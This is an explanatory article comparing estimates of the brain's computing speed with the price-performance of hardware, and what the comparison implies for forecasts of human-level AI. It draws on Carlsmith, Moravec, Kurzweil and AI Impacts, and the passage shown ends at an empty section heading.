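# Whether computer hardware already matches the human brain per dollar, and what that means for AI timelines

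## What human-level hardware means and why forecasters look for its date

Human-level hardware is computer hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain and costs no more than a human. The crossing is the date when such hardware first became, or will become, available. Forecasters have tried to estimate this date since the 1970s, some because they expected machines to match human abilities at about the time computers became fast and cheap enough.

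By many estimates, the crossing has already happened. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, an investigation for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. In 2020, ten graphics chips could supply that speed. At about $10,000 each, they cost $100,000 in total, which a worker paid $100 an hour earns in a thousand hours. Other estimates are far higher. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a range, taken from a 2008 study, of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a simulation of the human brain, depending on how much biological detail it has to include. At 2020 prices, hardware for the top of that range would cost about a million times the world's yearly economic output. Even if the crossing were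 certainly in the past, that would not settle when human-level AI will arrive, because such a system also needs software. Depending on how good the software is, the system may need less hardware than the brain estimate suggests, or far more.

### Measuring computation and its price

The usual measure of computing speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a thousand.

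Price-performance is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. The V100, the $10,000 chip in Carlsmith's comparison, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion, or 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar. That is about a twenty-fifth of the V100's price-performance, so the largest machine of a given year is a poor guide to the crossing.

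Brains do not multiply floating-point numbers, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain describes a computer speed judged sufficient to match it, given the right software. The true minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge across the river is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, the builder can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would do. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge is ill-posed. The brain estimate also leaves out memory and the rate at which a computer can move data, both of which real systems need.

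Human-level hardware concerns only running compute, the computation a finished AI system uses as it works. It does not include training compute, the total computation used to create the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself over many trials. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself in training. A laboratory could own a machine fast enough to run a human-level system and still lack the hardware or data to train one.

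### The hardware threshold and the software threshold

The definition of human-level hardware comes from *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive. It applies only if there is some natural way to describe the brain as performing computations. The "cost" in the definition could mean the cost of the food and oxygen that keep a brain going, but AI Impacts uses what people earn, very roughly $100 an hour, and so compares the cost of hardware with what an employer would otherwise pay a person. Human-level software uses hardware as efficiently as the human brain does to produce any behaviour a human can produce. Human-level hardware and software together make human-level AI, which can do what a brain does at the price of a human or less.

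Human-level AI can also arrive before both thresholds are met, because a surplus on one side can cover a shortfall on the other. A little algebra makes this exact. Let B be the brain estimate in FLOP/s, P the price-performance of hardware, and M the sum that buys hardware for as much as a human costs over the hardware's lifetime. Human-level hardware exists once

M × P ≥ B.

Now let s be the efficiency of the software relative to the brain, so that s = 1 is human-level software. A system with efficiency s needs B/s FLOP/s to do a brain's work, and it costs no more than a human once

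M × P × s ≥ B.

Software a tenth as efficient as the brain needs ten times human-level hardware, and more efficient software needs proportionally less. Forecasters adjust for this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, starts its estimate of the computation for the hardest tasks from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. It then raises the estimate to 10²⁴ FLOP a year on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This sets s at about 1/30 in the notation above, and *GATE* allows two orders of magnitude of error either way.

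Using a single number for s is a simplification, because software can be excellent at arithmetic and useless at folding laundry. For a task that nobody knows how to program or train software to do, s is zero and no amount of hardware helps. AI Impacts adds that large social changes may come before human-level AI, so for some of them the combined condition gives only a latest date.

### Why the date is worth knowing

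Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, gives a reason to be interested in the crossing despite all this. If the brain runs on simple algorithmic ideas, someone with enough hardware need only try a few brain-like programs to get human-level AI at once. If the brain depends on powerful undiscovered algorithms, matching its hardware is nearly irrelevant, because only an unimaginable amount of hardware could make up for not having them. Most possibilities lie between these extremes, with hardware and software both of some help, and across that range human-level AI is disproportionately likely to appear around the time of the crossing.

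How much likelier human-level AI becomes around the time hardware reaches the human level depends on how uncertain one is about software. Grace assumed that hardware becomes ten times cheaper about every four years. At that rate, if the efficiency of future software could fall anywhere within six orders of magnitude, the possible arrival dates for human-level AI span about 24 years, and only a modest share of the probability falls in the years around the hardware milestone.

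The date is informative even if it has already passed. Grace pointed out that people who knew it had passed uneventfully could rule out the view that AI progress depends only on hardware, and could begin to doubt views that give hardware almost as much weight. In 2015, it was hard to tell whether the date had passed. Using five existing estimates of the brain's computation, Grace found that hardware to match a brain cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. Two years later, AI Impacts put the chance that the date had already passed at 30%.

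### Moravec's curve

The classic forecasts share one method. The forecaster plots the computing speed that a fixed sum of money bought in each past year on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The forecaster then extends the line to find the year it reaches the brain's speed.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this repeatedly over thirty years. An early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the computers of the 1970s were a million times too weak and argued that ten years could close the gap. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that this timeline had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. *Mind Children* (1988) therefore relied on the ordinary fall in prices. It estimated the brain's speed at ten trillion (10¹³) operations per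 second and predicted that a computer of that speed would cost $10,000 in about 2020 or 2030.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extrapolated anew from the retina to the whole brain and raised the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS). The forecast date hardly moved, because computing prices had meanwhile fallen faster. A chart of 150 machines built since 1900 showed computing power per dollar doubling every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec expected home computers to reach the required speed before 2030, and thought such machines would make economic sense at a price of about $1,000.

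Ten years later, in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), Moravec judged a typical personal computer to be at least 10,000 times too weak and allowed 20 or 30 years to close the gap. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at the late-1990s pace of one a year and 27 years at one every two years. His new dates therefore assumed that prices would fall more slowly. He predicted a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and robots that surpass people well before 2050.

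The 1998 essay's hardware forecast has held up well. By 2020, the V100 offered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for ten times Moravec's price, with a decade left in the forecast period. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, but the conversion Grace used puts Moravec's estimate for the brain at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is easier for hardware to match.

Moravec expected AI software to advance as hardware allowed, and he based this on the field's history. By his account, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and the field stagnated. Once the power available to AI programs began to double every year, they became more capable. Programs that read printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers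 reached 10 MIPS, and learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples when computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec expected software to reach human level through successive generations of commercial robots, with minds comparable to a lizard's, then a mouse's, a monkey's and finally a human's.

Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. The economist Robin Hanson made a stronger objection in a published comment on the 1998 essay. He argued that progress had tracked computing speed in fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by speed. Those researchers worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec's evidence didn't show that faster machines would help there. Moravec replied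 that most human competence is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and enormous stores of accumulated knowledge. This answers McCarthy better than Hanson, because Moravec concedes that speed alone is not enough. Moravec also said it would count against his whole approach if some human or animal skills still eluded robots after their computers had the power to match an entire brain.

### Kurzweil's steeper curve

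The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the line more steeply. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) had computers match the brain by 2020, and Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, showed the working. The brain estimate multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by speed per $1,000 and found that even on a scale of factors of ten the line bent upwards. The rate of growth was itself growing, and the fitted formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

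10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In the essay's text, Kurzweil predicts that personal computers will match the brain around 2020, but the formula gives about 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept 2023. The 2001 projection also assumed that computers would use circuits specialised for neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards. These would be at least a hundred times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors, an advantage Kurzweil equated to about six years of progress.

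Kurzweil argued that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift the date by only a few years, and this formula supports him. The appendix puts a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more, and the formula reaches that speed in 2031 or 2032. But the shift is this small only because the formula assumes that growth accelerates. If hardware instead becomes ten times cheaper every four years, a thousandfold error delays the date by 12 years. At the slower recent rate that AI Impacts reported in 2017, a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, the delay is 30 to 48 years.

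Computing per dollar has since grown more slowly than the formula predicted. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, and concluded that events were on schedule. The formula predicted a factor of about 220,000 over that period, nearly twenty times more. The actual increase is still a doubling every 16 months, but growth did not accelerate as the early dates required.

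Kurzweil gave software a separate date. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020 and the software of intelligence to be largely mastered by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of the 2005 book, points out that Kurzweil shows that the tools for observing the brain improve exponentially, but never measures that progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will arrive on time.

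### What the curves leave out

The basic objection to dating AI by hardware is that a computer does nothing interesting without the right program. Kurzweil made the same point in *The Singularity*, an interview, saying that without the software one just has "an extremely fast calculator". Both forecasters accepted this and added arguments about where the software would come from, so the dispute is over those arguments rather than hardware price trends.

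Machine learning changes this objection but doesn't remove it. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so part of the software problem becomes a matter of having enough hardware, and a forecaster can estimate what that hardware will cost. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998. He described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to every robot. But as Carlsmith observes, it is an open question what abilities will result from what training.

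The date of the crossing depends on four inputs. The first is the brain estimate, which is by far the least certain, with published values up to 15 orders of magnitude apart. The second is the human cost, the hourly price of labour that hardware has to match, which sets the budget for a brain's worth of computation. Dividing the brain estimate by the human cost gives the price-performance that human-level hardware requires. The third input is the price-performance of hardware on sale, which has reached the crossing if it meets that requirement. The fourth is the rate at which price-performance grows, which is used to convert the gap between current and required price-performance into years until the crossing, or years since it.

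## How much computation it takes to do what a brain does

Published estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because they are not all estimates of the same quantity. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates a computing speed that is enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. One such task is writing a competent review, within a week, of a paper submitted to *Nature*. Only the machine's inputs and outputs matter, so it doesn't have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

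An amount of computation that is enough to match the brain may be far above the minimum needed, partly because the brain evolved under constraints that computers don't share. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, the two amounts would be close. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

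Carlsmith also finds four things people could mean by the speed "equivalent" to a brain: the speed that suffices for the brain's tasks by any method, the speed of a system that does them in a brain-like way, the speed of a system that engineers could realistically find or train, or a rating like the one on a computer's specification sheet. None of these yields a single number without further assumptions. For example, nobody has a principled rule for how brain-like a system has to be.

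A faithful emulation, which copies the brain's own processes in software, would perform the brain's tasks, so the computing speed needed to run it would be enough for them. But the tasks might need less, because much of the emulation's computation might go on detail that doesn't affect behaviour.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a branching fibre. The branches end at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those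 signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The core of the calculation is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The number of synapses follows from counts of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate is harder to establish. Recordings from living animals mostly show 0.01 to 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and may miss many nearly silent ones. Carlsmith relies more on evidence from the brain's energy use. In a 2003 study of the energy cost of spikes, Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, and calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assume far higher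 rates. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second allows 200 calculations per second for each connection. With one calculation per spike and Carlsmith's firing rates, the same number of connections needs only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The simplest model of a spike's effect is a single addition, in which the computer adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. This takes one FLOP, and the numbers need little precision because experiments suggest that a synapse has only a modest number of distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated effects, including the way a synapse's response rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates takes 40 FLOP to model.

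It also allows for learning, which Carlsmith considers one of the largest uncertainties in the method. In a common family of models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each change takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The gradient methods that train artificial neural networks roughly double the computation needed to run a network. Other forms of learning, such as the growth of new synapses, happen too rarely to add much. But neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, and some of those Carlsmith consulted were open to much higher figures.

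The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are far fewer than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. How much computation this takes depends on the model of the neuron, as these estimates from Carlsmith's report show.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time covered by an update | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
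|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than sufficient and uses the computation it requires as his upper figure for firing. This is partly because simpler models predict fairly well when real neurons fire, and because artificial networks are powerful even though their units are simpler still. The evidence on prediction is incomplete, since many of the experiments used neurons in a dish and experimenters can't yet record all the inputs a neuron receives in a living brain. Researchers also don't know how accurate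 the predictions have to be, because they don't know what task most neurons perform.

The brain has other ways to send signals. Neurons release slow-spreading molecules, some so rarely that a cell may need about 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, also respond to neural activity. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these mechanisms adds much to the total computation, mainly because most of the experts with a view treat them as secondary.

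Carlsmith estimates that synaptic transmission, firing and learning each take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because he started from one FLOP per spike, added two orders of magnitude as a margin, and noted that plausible models of the other processes fell within the resulting range.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, is a natural choice because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling up means multiplying this figure by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. Carlsmith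 shows that this ratio ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is absent, and adapt to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of ganglion cells, the neurons whose million or so fibres form the optic nerve. These networks outperform various simpler models on natural images. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that networks of this kind would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

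Moravec's estimate is probably too low to cover everything the retina does, and the estimate from the networks may be much too high, because nobody has shown that the task requires networks that large. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, since it is more specialised than most brain tissue and changes less with experience. Carlsmith treats the higher estimate as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

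The other functional estimate uses image classifiers. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep pace. Let k be the factor by which a classifier would have to grow to match human recognition fully, and let f be the share of the brain's capacity that does this work. Then

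brain estimate = 10¹⁰ × k / f.

With k = 10 and f between 0.1% and 1%, the result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With k = 100 and f between 0.01% and 0.1%, it is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. With k = 1,000 and f between 0.003% and 0.03%, it is 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The smallest values of f correspond to 1% of the primary visual cortex, the region that first processes signals from the eyes.

Carlsmith describes these values of k and f as very made-up. The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the classifiers of 2020 failed on altered images that people recognise easily. But the exercise gives a sense of how extreme the assumptions have to be before the answer goes well above 10¹⁷. About 1% of the primary visual cortex would have to do the work of more than a thousand of these classifiers running at full speed. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't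 much too low.

### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what any computer can do with that power. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a device must give off when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal 20-watt computer could therefore perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With eight bits erased per FLOP the limit is about 10²¹, and with the multiplication circuits of current chips it is about 10¹⁹.

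These limits do not set a strict upper bound on the brain estimate. They apply to a computer that works in FLOP, and the brain may not work that way. It could use physical processes that use little energy but that a digital computer would need a great many FLOP to reproduce. In theory, a machine can also do very complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

Even so, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower. One argument is that the brain uses much more energy than physics requires. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. If that held for all 20 watts the brain uses, it would process roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. Bits are not FLOP, so this is only a rough check, but it is hard to reconcile with estimates near 10²¹ FLOP per second.

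### The communication method

Large computers often spend much of their time waiting for data to move from one part to another. The TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark measures how well a computer copes with this. The computer builds a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) points out that the brain is also a graph, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. Each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 2 times per second, the brain scores 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record in 2015 was 2.3 × 10¹³, held by the supercomputer Sequoia. By this measure, the brain was somewhere between about as fast as Sequoia and thirty times as fast.

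To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on eight leading supercomputers and found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Carlsmith reports that applying this ratio to the brain gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This result depends mainly on the supercomputer ratio. A traversed edge in the brain is the same event as a spike through a synapse, which the mechanistic method counts as 1 to 100 FLOP. The supercomputer ratio implies 500 to 600. But that ratio depends on how engineers balance processors against connections in machines built for other purposes, and nothing in the brain determines it. Christiano's direct comparison gives a much lower answer. He loosely estimated the brain's capacity to move information and found it comparable or inferior to that of a V100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That reasoning puts the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s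 or less, at least a hundred times below the AI Impacts figure. Carlsmith vetted neither calculation and gives them little weight.

### How likely each figure is

Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The chance that 10¹⁵ is too little could therefore be almost one half, and these estimates don't determine how that chance is spread over the six orders of magnitude up to 10²¹.

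Carlsmith also gives a median of about 10¹⁵ for a narrower quantity, the FLOP/s needed to run the type of brain model that best fits the mechanistic evidence.

These probabilities are Carlsmith's own degrees of belief. He trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, but they were not a representative sample, and he thinks the way he came to interview them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. It is also easier to argue that some amount of computation would be enough for a task than to prove that the task could not be done with less.

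### The case for a higher figure

The largest published estimates come from work on brain emulation. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, their estimates start at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations and rise to 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for an emulation that includes the metabolome, the brain's small-molecule chemistry. Tracking the states of protein complexes would take 10²⁷, and modelling the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants broadly agreed that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and the metabolome.

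If they were right, an emulation would need at least a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. But the workshop attracted people particularly interested in copying brains, and their question was how much detail a copy needs. A system that only has to do the brain's tasks can leave out any detail that doesn't affect performance. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith notes that multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 updates a second, the method used elsewhere in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, gives 10¹⁹ for the spiking network instead of 10¹⁸.

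Much of the gap between these figures and the mechanistic range comes from how often the simulation updates each synapse. If a program updates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, it needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most. This reduces the computation by a factor of at least a thousand, and it is reasonable as long as nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes. If learning depends on chemistry that changes continuously, the reduction could disappear.

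Individual neurons could also be more complicated than simple models assume. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

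Carlsmith finds this result suggestive but not strong. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might do the same job. They also matched voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a system that takes a lot of computation to predict, such as a hurricane, can't necessarily do that much useful computation itself. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing directly whether a living neuron can, by teaching it a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

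One counterargument is that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, also do some of the computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and its model simply adds them up, at 1 FLOP each, then applies one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each apply such an operation before passing their results to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree can't have more branches than inputs, so on these assumptions the total can grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

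The argument is weaker for a model that computes only when spikes arrive. At one spike per second per synapse, 1,000 inputs deliver about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 dendritic branches have to be recomputed every millisecond at 10 FLOP each, the model needs a thousand times more computation. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computation needed for firing.

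A recent estimate is also higher than Carlsmith's central figure. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose that the brain stores and processes information in rhythmic patterns of activity within small groups of neurons. They calculate the brain's speed in two ways. One gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the other gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

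The lower result comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. That firing rate is a maximum, set by the brief recovery period after each spike, and neurons average far less. At Carlsmith's average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is within the mechanistic range.

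Ma and Guo get the higher result by starting from a storage capacity of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes and calculating how many floating-point operations it would take to go through all of it every 50 milliseconds. They reach that capacity by assuming that the timing of a neuron's activity can carry information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, whereas a spike lasts about a millisecond.

Ma and Guo defend their estimate with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum power of 2.37 watts for 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is close to the figure of about 3 watts that they say the brain spends on computing and communication. But any lower estimate also satisfies the limit, so the match doesn't favour theirs. They take the 3 watts from Lennie's study, whose energy figures rule out average rates above a few spikes per second. Their paper gives little reason to raise the range.

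A more general reason for caution is how much we don't know about the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. The main obstacle appears to be a lack of data about how the neurons work rather than a lack of computing speed. Carlsmith also points out that scientists widely believed the brain had ten glia for each neuron until better counts found about one. Errors like this could make the brain estimate too high or too low.

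### The case for a lower figure

Counting components can greatly overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith shows this by applying the mechanistic method to a V100, a chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Simulating the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor also took about a million times as much computation as the original chip had done.

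Neurons could be like transistors in this respect. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent a single quantity reliably. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. Digital hardware doesn't need this redundancy, so a program might replace a whole group of neurons with a few numbers. Carlsmith would have investigated this possibility first if he'd had more time. Overall, he finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it.

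It is hard to say how much less computation a simplified model of the brain would need than a detailed simulation. A programmer who knows what a pocket calculator does can replace a simulation of its circuits with a single multiplication, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about most of the brain. A model could also be too simple to do the brain's tasks.

Leaving out whole brain regions saves less computation than one might expect. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the neurons, and a few people live without one, some with only mild effects on their intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use. Skilled movements, such as a surgeon's, probably depend on it.

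Even without these savings, the mechanistic count gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less if one assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one spike per second and one FLOP per spike. The lower synapse count has some support, because more than half of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses each. The 10,000 synapses of a large cortical neuron are therefore a poor guide to the average. The assumption of one FLOP per spike is weaker. It leaves almost no room for learning or complicated dendrites, unless those processes need little computation or a better algorithm offsets what they need. If 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is right, a single V100 was fast enough.

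The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, guessing that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers managed it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

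Vision alone would be a problem for the 286. It executes one or two million instructions per second, while a video feed of 640 by 480 pixels at ten frames a second delivers about three million pixels per second, so the chip could not execute even one instruction per pixel. It can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is very little room for what an educated adult knows. The guess about a 1995 computer is harder to refute because it concerns the minimum computation needed, which no one knows how to calculate. It is compatible with Carlsmith's report, which estimates only how much would be enough. The guess matters little for the crossing, since software that takes centuries to write doesn't help a forecaster decide what hardware to wait for.

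### Memory and bandwidth

A computer also has to store what a brain knows and deliver it to the processor in time. Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model is in the table above, simulated a brain-sized network. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step.

Memory requirements could greatly increase the number of chips needed. Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, which by a rough calculation comes to about 60 to 600 terabytes for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The larger version of the V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding a brain's synapses would take roughly 1,800 to 18,000 of these chips, whereas ten supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

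Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, is a separate limit. To process a spike, a computer must read the strength of the synapse it arrives at. A V100 can read about 0.9 terabytes per second from its memory, enough for the strengths of about 1.5 × 10¹² synapses at 4.7 bits each, but it can do about 10¹⁴ additions per second. If a model handles each synapse separately and needs one addition per spike, the V100's arithmetic units would be idle more than 98% of the time.

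Software that isn't built like a brain can need less memory and bandwidth. An image classifier applies the same learned numbers to every part of a picture, while the visual cortex has separate synapses for each part of the visual field. A company that runs an AI system for many users can process their requests together, so the chip can use each number it reads from memory for all of them. No one knows how much such methods would reduce the memory needed to do everything a brain does. Carlsmith sets the problem aside by assuming there is enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy.

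## What a human costs and what a dollar of hardware buys

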